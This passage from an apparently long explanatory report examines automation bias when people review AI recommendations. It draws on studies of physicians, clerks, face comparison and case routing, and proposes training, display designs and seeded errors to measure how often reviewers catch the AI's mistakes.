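A course ten times as long did not stop an AI's errors from affecting doctors' diagnoses. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the results critically. In the summer of 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT,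 and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Half of the doctors got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning behind them and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

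The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did not lower accuracy in the three unaltered ones, the second group was right in roughly six in ten of the altered cases. Many of its doctors therefore either noticed the error or never relied on the advice.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, and errors still got through. With no untrained doctors for comparison, the trial can't show how many errors the course prevented, if any.

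Some of the damage may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. A doctor who spotted a planted error and ignored it would still have lacked the help that a correct recommendation gave the other group. The same researchers' trial with 60 trained doctors, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that this help can be substantial. Doctors needed at least ten hours of instruction to enter, according to the registration details in Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to a language model as well as conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%.

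The 29-point gap in the Pakistani trial measures the value of access to the model for trained doctors, because everyone in it had taken a course, including those without the model. So it doesn't show how much the training contributed. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes, didn't select doctors for AI training, and access to the model barely helped them. But the contrast may not be due to training, because the two trials used different doctors, and those without a model in the GPT-4 trial scored far higher than their counterparts in Pakistan, which left less room for improvement.

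The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the trained doctors who could use it. The doctors therefore missed some good advice, though it isn't clear whether the course had made them too suspicious of the model or they hadn't got the same answers from it.

To find out whether the course helps doctors tell good advice from bad or only makes them suspicious, researchers would need four groups, with doctors randomly assigned to take the course or not and to receive error-free or flawed advice. If the course helped them tell the difference, trained doctors would lose less from flawed advice than untrained doctors and gain just as much from error-free advice. If it only made them suspicious, they would still lose less from flawed advice but would also gain less from error-free advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026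 trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, instead tests a nudge added to the review.

### Feeling better informed

Staff feedback on a course is a poor guide to what staff can do, though an office that buys a course will probably judge it that way. The Estonian pupils who read the full lesson reported learning more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, yet they judged its answers no better. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI, including how well they knew its limits, had practically no correlation with their scores on the problems.

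In Kupfer and colleagues' study, participants who had been warned rated their own decisions at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the control group, though their choices were no better. The higher ratings were partly justified, because half of the rating questions asked whether participants had considered all the information or accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked, and the warned group had checked more. But a manager who saw only these ratings would conclude that the warning had improved hiring.

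People who know more about AI may also be more overconfident when they use it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it more. The study compared people who already differed in AI literacy, so it doesn't show that a course would have this effect. To find out what a course did for its clerks, the office would have to test them before and after the course on claims where it already knew whether the recommendation was right, and count how often they accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones.

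## Does practice on the system's own mistakes help?

A general course can teach the benefits clerk that AI systems make mistakes, but not where this system makes them. Onboarding that uses the system's own mistakes might teach that. The clerk would work through old claims that the system got wrong, notice that many involved one-off payments, and learn to look closely at the last payslip.

When errors are rare, it is very useful to know where they cluster. Suppose 40 of the office's 1,000 claims include a one-off payment, and the AI is wrong on 30 of those. The other 960 claims contain the remaining 20 errors. A clerk who checks the 40 carefully might catch 27 of the 30 errors and wrongly change one of the ten correct recommendations. Even if this clerk approved everything else unread, the office would make 24 wrong decisions, compared with 50 with no clerk and 115 with the clerk in the earlier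 example, who changed recommendations of every kind. The new clerk's catch rate is slightly lower (54% rather than 60%), but the false alarm rate is about 0.1% rather than 10%. By the usual formulas, d′ is about 3.2 for the new clerk and 1.5 for the earlier one.

This only works if the errors do cluster, if somebody finds the cluster, and if clerks remember what they learned about it.

### Alarms that failed in practice

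*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 23 engineering students ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended what to do. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

The students spent one four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the rest, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback to make sure they knew what it had missed.

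Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, but later missed two and misdiagnosed the last fault.

| Share of students who | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault it missed | 22% | 18% |
| Acted on its wrong diagnosis | about three in four | about three in four |

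Practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Students who had practised with missed alarms looked at about a third more readings while everything seemed normal. When the aid named a fault, they checked its diagnosis no more thoroughly than the other students did. If the same happened in the benefits office, a clerk who had practised on out-of-date documents that the system failed to mark in red would start checking dates, but would go on approving wrongful refusals.

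Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by two of the same researchers, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice instead of missing faults. Trainees then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no extra checking when it reported no faults. The researchers conclude that training should include failures of every function that people rely on.

When the aid missed a second fault, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as those who had practised. They seem to have learned from one real failure what the others had learned from practice. So the main benefit of the practice was that the first failure happened when nothing was at stake. A benefits clerk may never learn this from ordinary work, because the clerk doesn't find out about a wrong refusal if the claimant gives up.

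More checking doesn't guarantee that people will catch an error, either. About one in five of the students who acted on the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings needed to show it was wrong. They drew the wrong conclusion from those readings, and practice in looking wouldn't fix that.

The study had only 23 students, so the percentages represent a handful of people. The difference at the first missed fault is probably too large to be due to chance, but a study this small could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect on commission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That conclusion is compatible with this experiment, since practice made omission errors much rarer without eliminating them.

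### Finding the mistakes worth practising on

Bahner and colleagues knew how their aid would fail because they had programmed it to, but an office that buys an AI system has to discover its weak spots. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search for weak spots and built a training session from the results. The main task in their study was to decide whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light.

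In the first stage of the study, 25 people without training judged images alone and then with the AI's answer on screen, along with a button for using it. The records showed which images people got right on their own and when they chose to rely on the AI.

Software then converted each image into a point in a mathematical space, where similar images lie close together. An algorithm searched this space for groups of images on which people's habits served them badly, because they either used the AI's answer when they should have ignored it or ignored it when they should have used it. It scored each possible group by how much a simple rule would help:

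gain = errors people make by habit − errors they would make by following the rule

Suppose people make 40 errors on 100 images of highways at night, but would make only 25 if they always ignored the AI on those images. The rule "ignore the AI on highways at night" then has a gain of 15. The algorithm kept groups that had a large enough gain and were neither too small nor too large. It could also require that most cases in a group called for the same action. It considered only two actions, using the AI's answer and ignoring it.

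People can't learn a region of mathematical space, so a language model described each group in words. It received captions of 15 images from inside the group and five from outside, and wrote a description that distinguished them. The software then looked for an image outside the group that fitted the description well and one inside that fitted it badly, and the language model used these counterexamples to revise its description. In one case, the first description was of a highway at night in any weather. It omitted that the roads were empty, because captions don't mention the absence of cars. After two rounds of counterexamples, the description specified an uncongested highway.

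In the last step, the training itself, trainees judged one image from each group and could use the AI's answer. After each image, they found out whether they and the AI were right. The screen then showed which group the image belonged to, whether to use or ignore the AI there, and how accurate people and the AI were on that group, with more examples to look through. At the end, trainees repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

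The description may matter as much as the examples. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, trainees had to work out for themselves what the AI's weak spots had in common. Only half described the weak spots accurately, and that half performed significantly better than the rest. A clerk who sees five wrongly refused claims may not realise that all five involve holiday pay, so it is safer for the trainer to point this out.

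### Results on two tasks

Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on traffic lights and on multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered the multiple-choice questions and gave a one-sentence explanation for each answer. Each condition in the traffic-light test had about 50 participants recruited online. Everyone, trained or not, first read a card giving the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on some broad categories.

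| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After onboarding, with live advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Live advice but no onboarding | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. People who used the AI without onboarding did slightly worse than the AI alone, while those who had onboarding did better than it and took about six seconds per image instead of eight.

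Onboarding made no difference on the questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people already had the information they needed from GPT-3.5's explanations, because these sometimes stated that the model couldn't answer. The AI was also about 20 points more accurate than people on their own, which left fewer cases where ignoring it would help.

"Live advice" was the relevant rule, shown on screen next to the AI's answer as people worked. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that people who got this advice without the training did worse. They did on the questions, where their accuracy fell by about five points and they took six seconds longer on each one, though the fall in accuracy wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But on traffic lights, people with only the advice did about four points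 better than people with neither, which could also be due to chance. Mozannar told MIT News that advice without training seems to confuse people, and that they also dislike being told what to do.

The people in the experiment got advice on whether to trust each recommendation while they were trying to answer. Nobody explained the rules to them beforehand, as a trainer would at a briefing, so the experiment doesn't show that telling a clerk about holiday pay without a drill is useless.

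It is also unclear which part of the training worked. One group practised with feedback but without descriptions, on images chosen by a different algorithm. They scored 80.4%, which wasn't significantly better than no training, whereas the full method was. Mozannar and colleagues argue from this that familiarity with the task can't explain the gain. But the two kinds of training differed by only about two points, which could easily be chance, so ordinary practice with feedback may have provided much of the benefit.

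The biggest gap in these results for a reviewer is that accuracy combines the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Trained participants pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of the traffic-light images, and untrained participants on 16.5%. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore have come from accepting more good answers rather than catching more bad ones. That would still be an improvement, but it would not help a claimant whom the AI had wrongly refused.

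The benefits office would struggle to copy this method exactly. It has no record of what its clerks would decide without the AI. Its system's mistakes would also be much harder to collect, because the traffic-light AI was wrong about four times as often. In the invented example, an expert would have to re-examine 1,000 claims to find the 30 holiday pay errors. But an office doesn't need an algorithm to notice 30 refusals with the same cause. An experienced officer could make good progress in a few hours with a list of successful appeals.

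### Reading about a system and working with it

Onboarding could also mean giving people a description of the system or time to try it out. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in a computer game with 60 participants, nearly all regular gamers. Each participant flew one aircraft while software flew another, and together they searched a map for targets and identified weapons that could damage their aircraft. Twenty participants read a six-page document about how the software made decisions and what it was good at, twenty flew a practice round with it, and the other twenty only learned how to give it commands.

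All three groups scored similarly in the next four rounds, averaging 1,287 points with the document, 1,295 with joint practice and 1,275 with neither. In a three-question quiz about what the software would do, both trained groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the untrained group averaged 1.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

Training did change how people played. The software's aircraft could take more damage, so it made sense to send it after the weapons. People who had read the document adopted this tactic fastest, though eight of them said they needed a round or two to apply what they had read. Many then stuck to it so cautiously that they missed the highest scores. People who had practised with the software were more willing to experiment, particularly with its automatic mode, which some of the others avoided because they didn't understand it. Those who had practised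 also found that the game was more frustrating and took more effort. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration.

General knowledge of AI didn't seem to help people understand this system. Among those who had read the document or practised, people with experience of AI scored lower on the quiz than people without it (1.45 against 2.11). The numbers are small, but the researchers suspect that the experienced participants made assumptions about how such software works that were wrong in this case. A clerk who has just taken an AI literacy course might make the same mistake.

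Practice may need some guidance too. Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* that people given early guidance on using an AI partner in a logistics game worked with it more robustly than people who learned at their own pace, and tended to score higher. Using the AI when the stakes were highest mattered most.

In both experiments, people worked alongside software towards a shared score. A reviewer's job is narrower, and a clerk usually can't try out a benefits system by giving it odd commands. But the clerk could enter invented claims in a test version and see which ones it refuses, which would serve much the same purpose as the practice round.

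### Measuring what people learned

An office would need more than average scores to judge its onboarding. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes measuring how people act on right and wrong AI outputs before and after onboarding, using records of their decisions instead of asking whether they trust the system. Several of the proposed measures are the catch rate and false alarm rate under other names. Others, such as how often people switch from a correct judgement to a wrong one, require a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer.

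Lee also proposes a single figure called the reliance slope, the share of right outputs that people accept minus the share of wrong outputs that they accept. In terms of the catch rate k and the false alarm rate f, this is

(1 − f) − (1 − k) = k − f

The benefits clerk with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a slope of 0.50. The slope can rise even when decisions get worse, although a higher slope is supposed to mean that people adjust better to whether the AI is right. The stern memo in the earlier example, which only made the clerk more suspicious, would raise the slope to 0.56 (78% minus 22%), but it would also raise the number of wrong decisions in 1,000 claims from 115 to about 220. An office that used the slope to judge its training could mistake this change for an improvement.

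Training sessions full of errors could cause the same problem. If half the practice recommendations are wrong, clerks may expect half of the real ones to be wrong. The trainer can include plenty of correct recommendations, and should tell clerks how rare errors are in real work.

### Face comparison courses

Agencies were training people to compare faces long before they trained reviewers of AI decisions, and researchers have tested some of the face-comparison courses properly. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed 11 courses used by police, passport, border and security agencies or sold by a biometrics company. All of them taught facial anatomy, told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, and included exercises with feedback. Only two mentioned how often people get such comparisons wrong.

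The researchers tested people before and after four of these courses, and compared them with people who took unrelated or ineffective training.

| Course | Trainees | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | None on any of three tests |
| Half a day in person | 204 staff of an Australian agency | None on any of three tests |
| Three days in person | 32 UK police officers and staff | Small gains on two tests with good photographs, none on casework images |

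After the half-day course, 93% of trainees thought they had improved. The three-day course helped least on images like those in the trainees' own cases, such as a mugshot next to a still from a security camera. Trainees scored 72% on these afterwards, and students who hadn't taken the course scored 71%. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of security professionals and fake IDs, likewise argues that research informs very few courses of this kind. It recommends practice with feedback on varied photographs, including different pictures of the same person.

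Yet a lesson of about two minutes has since improved accuracy, which the half-day course didn't. Towler and colleagues had asked professional facial examiners, who are better at this task than most people, to rate how similar 11 features looked in pairs of faces. Their ratings of ears and of marks such as moles and scars best predicted whether the two faces belonged to the same person. Untrained people paid too little attention to these features. In *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*, Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) report that the short lesson, which told people to compare ears and marks, improved their accuracy by 6%, nearly half of the examiners' advantage.

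Carragher and colleagues then gave the same lesson to people identifying faces partly covered by a mask. Ninety participants judged 84 pairs of faces, read 14 slides about either ears and marks or resolving conflicts, and judged another 84 pairs. The lesson on ears and marks improved performance by about 5%.

A course's length seems to matter less than whether it directs people to the evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, though these studies didn't compare the courses directly, and their participants and tests differed. The longer courses covered the whole face, while the short lesson covered the two features that experts found most informative. For the benefits office, this would mean spending less time going through every screen and more on the payslip.

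#### Five minutes on AI-generated faces

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on a related task in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Participants had to spot AI-generated faces rather than review an AI's decisions, but the training used examples of the AI's mistakes. Trainees saw generated faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or a strange hairline, then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the flaws again. The training took about five minutes.

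Untrained people of ordinary ability recognised only about 30% of the generated faces as fake. Super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at identifying faces, recognised 41%. Training helped both groups about equally. Gray and colleagues take this as a sign that super-recognisers' natural advantage comes from something other than spotting flaws.

In one version of the experiments, participants saw a real and a generated face side by side and had to pick the generated one. Being more suspicious of faces in general can't improve anyone's score on that test, so the gain means that trained people had become better at telling the faces apart.

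Other short courses on fake faces have had mixed results. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which examples of flaws and continuous feedback improved accuracy by about 10%. In another study they cite, three kinds of training brought people to around 60% accuracy, which was not reliably better than the 51% of an untrained group.

### How long the lesson lasts and how far it reaches

Most of these studies tested people minutes or hours after training, but a clerk has to remember the lesson for months. Bahner and colleagues' students and Carragher and colleagues' participants practised and took the test in the same session, and the police staff on the three-day course took their final tests the next day. Mozannar's team told MIT News that they wanted to run larger studies of short-term and long-term effects. An office could retest its clerks after a month or two, or put known errors into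 their live work to see whether the clerks still catch them.

Training seems to help with a new kind of case only when the evidence people learned to use is still there. People who learned to look at ears and marks on uncovered faces could do the same with masked faces, because masks leave the ears visible. The police staff learned to compare fine details, which may be why they improved on sharp photographs but not on blurred or pixelated ones. Bahner and colleagues' trainees didn't apply their experience of missed alarms to wrong diagnoses, even though the same aid produced both. A clerk who has practised on holiday pay might therefore do well with redundancy pay, which also appears on a payslip as a one-off payment, but miss a claim where the system has confused two people with the same name.

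An update to the AI can make the training out of date. How much harm this does depends on how the trainer worded the lesson. Mozannar and colleagues' rules tell people to use or ignore the AI in certain cases. If an update fixed the AI's trouble with highways at night, people who kept ignoring it there would miss good answers. A rule to check the last payslip for one-off payments is safer, because if the system starts handling them correctly, a clerk who follows the rule loses only a minute. Neither kind of rule helps with mistakes that the update introduces, and a clerk who has learned to look for mistakes in payslips may be slow to look elsewhere.

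Mozannar told MIT News that training has to change as AI models and people's perceptions of them change, and Lee wants evaluations of onboarding to test whether skills carry over to new versions of a model. The office could run its old practice claims through each new version before clerks start using it. This would show which mistakes the supplier has fixed, so the trainer could drop those examples. Someone would have to check a fresh sample of the new version's recommendations to find new mistakes.

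## Can the design of the review step make up for short training?

An office can change what clerks see and do during a review as well as what they learn beforehand. A clerk may forget a briefing about holiday pay within months, but an on-screen link to the right line of the payslip appears with every claim. Some of these changes help briefly trained reviewers a lot, while others only make them more willing to accept the AI's answer. Most of the changes also take time or create new ways to miss an error.

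### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing a recommendation sways the clerk, the obvious remedy is to hide it until the clerk has decided. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in two online experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. The experiments imitated RisCanvi, a system that assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it, and they disagree with it only about 3% of the time.

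In the first experiment, 150 Spanish participants read about three crimes. Each crime came with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all to innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants gave their own judgement (high, medium or low) first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The others did this in the opposite order.

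| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, when the AI was wrong | 66% | 37% |
| Own judgement, in both cases where the AI was right | 35% | 63% |
| Answer with the AI's rating on screen, when the AI was wrong | 43% | 34% |

On the third case, people who judged first did much better than the others until they saw the AI's rating. Afterwards, 43% of them were right, against 34% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before seeing the rating and only 32 were right at the end. Ten ended up with the AI's answer and another 32 chose "medium", so the AI seems to have made people doubt a correct answer more often than it led them to adopt its wrong one. A benefits clerk has no "medium" option and would have to keep or abandon the original decision.

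The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements, and people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong and the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. But once both groups could see the rating, 31% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

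Judging first worked better in earlier studies that Agudo and colleagues cite. In one, people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. In another, people who estimated the carbohydrates in meals before seeing advice followed wrong advice less often, though they still followed some of it. Judging first may therefore help with some tasks, but an office would have to test whether it helps with benefit claims.

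Agudo and colleagues suggest going further, with the person deciding, the AI giving a second opinion, and someone else settling any disagreement. Suppose clerks who haven't seen the AI's recommendation decide 85% of claims correctly, and the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims. If their mistakes were independent, the clerk and the AI would disagree on 185 claims, which would go to a senior officer, and agree on a wrong answer in only seven or eight. But if clerks repeated half of the AI's errors, perhaps because they hadn't been taught about holiday pay either, 25 wrong decisions would get through.

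This arrangement takes a lot of staff time. Clerks have to work out every claim from the beginning, so the AI saves them no time, and the senior officer has to examine nearly one claim in five. But the office now has a record of what its clerks would have decided alone, which it lacked before.

### A traffic light for each case

A signal about the individual claim might help the clerk see which recommendation to doubt, which a general warning can't do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues had 72 doctors diagnose six written cases. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors the researchers had added. For one group, a line at the top also gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and each recommendation came with a confidence rating and a red, orange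 or green light.

According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% would average 87% and turn the light red. A single low rating could therefore trigger a warning, and a wrong recommendation would get a green light only if all three ratings were 100%.

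Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the real benefit could be slight or substantial. The same doctors got both the light and the reminder about accuracy, so their effects can't be separated. The score also combines cases with right and wrong recommendations, so some of the gain may have come from accepting more good advice. Every doctor had at least ten hours of training in using language models, so the cues supplemented training rather than replacing it.

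#### When the light is wrong

AI models produce the light, and it may have been more reliable in the trial than it would be in a hospital. The researchers had planted the errors, so none of the models were rating their own mistakes. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own, and might be as confident in them as it was when it made them. The other two models might also miss some of the same mistakes.

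Suppose the benefits office adds a light, but the models that control it also mistakenly count holiday pay as regular income. The light turns red for 15 of the 20 other errors but for none of the 30 holiday pay errors. A clerk who reads the red claims carefully and approves the rest unread might catch 14 of the 50 errors, whereas the clerk in the earlier example caught 30 without a light. The office could discover this by checking a sample of green claims, but not by checking only whether red lights were usually justified.

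People also find reassurance in signals that carry no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each listing based on the car's photographs and technical details. Some participants saw only this verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the details alone, or both.

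The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the AI was right. But when people could see that the separate verdicts agreed, they overrode only 25% of the wrong overall verdicts, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't see this. Seeing the separate verdicts disagree had almost no effect on what people did.

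| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The richer display made decisions more accurate because people more often followed an AI that was usually right. They were hardly better at telling good advice from bad. By the signal detection formulas, their ability to do so (d′) was about 0.3 with the simplest display and 0.4 with the richest, while their lean towards accepting advice (c) rose from about 0.3 to 0.6. The fall in overrides is less certain than the rise in following correct advice. It could be due to chance when all four displays are compared, but it was statistically significant when Mishra and colleagues compared everyone who saw the separate verdicts (35.8%) with everyone who didn't (41.9%).

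One of their suggestions is to show the separate verdicts only when they differ, which would remove the false reassurance. The benefits office could similarly show red lights and no green ones. But clerks would soon learn that no light means green, so they would still need to know which kinds of error the light misses.

### Links to the evidence

A clerk can check a link to the passage behind a recommendation, but not a confidence rating. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to provide such links for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Companies that buy unpaid debts ask the court for judgment against people who haven't responded to a claim. Staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. The researchers examined 188 cases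 in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, and that in 10% the court should have awarded less.

For each requirement, the assistant finds the relevant pages, and a language model picks out the quotes and tables that matter. Software checks that these appear in the file. The model then writes its recommendation using only the confirmed quotes and tables. The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

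The researchers tested the assistant on 66 law students, who first received 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's attorneys. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements than students without it, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. The assistant helped most when students had to search for a fact. With it, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment. It made little difference to how accurately they checked that the request for judgment matched the original complaint, which involves less searching.

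The assistant seems to have helped students tell defective cases from sound ones, rather than just making them more trusting or more suspicious. For minor defects, which a company can fix by amending its complaint, students with the assistant rejected 89% of the defective cases, compared with 86% for students without it, and wrongly rejected 18% of the sound ones, compared with 31%. They also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted a few that students without it avoided. Only a few cases had serious defects, so the results for those are much less certain.

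The study can't show how much the links contributed, because no group saw the recommendations without them. The assistant was accurate on its own, and students who used it did only one to three points better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Worledge and colleagues cite other research in which verifiable evidence reduced over-reliance, while explanations of a model's reasoning often increased it.

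The form of an explanation may matter too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, an article on HealthManagement.org, describes a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model gave them a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well. Perhaps step-by-step reasoning is easier than a list to check against the scan.

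A link also leads only to the evidence the AI used, so the reviewer may miss whatever it overlooked. If the benefits system cites the total at the bottom of the payslip, a clerk who follows the link will find that the total is over the limit. It would be safer for the screen to open the whole last payslip whenever the system recommends refusal because of income, whatever passage it cites.

The Los Angeles study also suggests a cheaper way to improve review. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects serious enough to justify rejection. Students working without the AI assistant rejected about 73% of cases with such defects. They had a list of requirements to work through and ten minutes instead of the court's four, and they were probably more careful than they would be in everyday work. Even so, the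 checklist and extra time may have helped these newcomers at least as much as the AI did.

### Choosing which cases people see

An office could also have people review only the cases where they are likely to improve on the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) studied how to choose these cases. They had about 1,500 Americans judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers had calibrated them, so that about nine in ten of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true.

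People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI put the chances at 50%. The researchers estimated that this reduced effort lowered accuracy only slightly. People lost more accuracy by overriding a confident AI because they overrated their own knowledge. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right about 62% of the time, so they were useful in those cases. The researchers calculated that the AI should decide alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and leave the rest to people. They then tested this and other arrangements on another 2,000 participants.

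| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing up the work helped, but showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain statements added almost nothing. When people decided every statement, showing them one of only three possible estimates worked as well as showing the exact figures (72.5%). So a traffic-light display need not lose much useful information if the confidence behind it is well calibrated.

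As AI improves, people have less to add. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to estimate how accurate decisions would be if people worked with GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, a leading model in mid-2026. On its own, the model judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. Giving people the 13.9% of statements on which they would do better than the model would raise accuracy to only 86.7%. If people decided every statement after seeing the model's estimates, accuracy would fall to about 83%. These projections assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's.

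The same approach could make the benefits clerk useful. With a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the clerk reduces errors only if the AI is wrong about more than one in seven of the claims they review. Suppose the AI is unsure about 200 of the 1,000 claims, and is wrong about 40 of those and 10 of the other 800. If the clerk reviews only the 200, they catch 24 errors and introduce 16. The office then makes 42 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if the AI decides alone and 115 if the clerk reviews everything. The uncertain claims may also be harder for the clerk, which would reduce or eliminate the benefit.

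It would also disappear if the AI were confident when it was wrong. A system that treats holiday pay as ordinary income may rate those claims as high-confidence, and then nobody would look at them. This can happen even with a well-calibrated system, because it can be right about 96% of its high-confidence claims and still be wrong about nearly every one with holiday pay. The office would have to keep checking a random sample of the claims that aren't sent to a clerk.

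Agarwal and colleagues' main calculations also count every mistake equally, which is reasonable for statements from Wikipedia but not for decisions about people's incomes. Because a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, the office could let the system approve payments when its confidence is high and send every refusal to a clerk.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The office can't tell whether any of these changes works unless it knows how many of the AI's errors its clerks catch. Airports face a similar problem, because real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for years without seeing one. In threat image projection, software inserts pictures of guns, knives or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The software then shows the screener whether they caught or missed the fake item, and records the result.

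An office could do the same with seeded errors, which are known mistakes deliberately placed in the review queue. It would take old claims that the system got wrong, change the names and dates, and mix them in with the day's work. The software would have to remove each one after the clerk's decision, so that no letter or payment went out.

If clerks catch a share k of n seeded errors, the approximate 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is

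k ± 1.96 × √[k(1 − k) / n]

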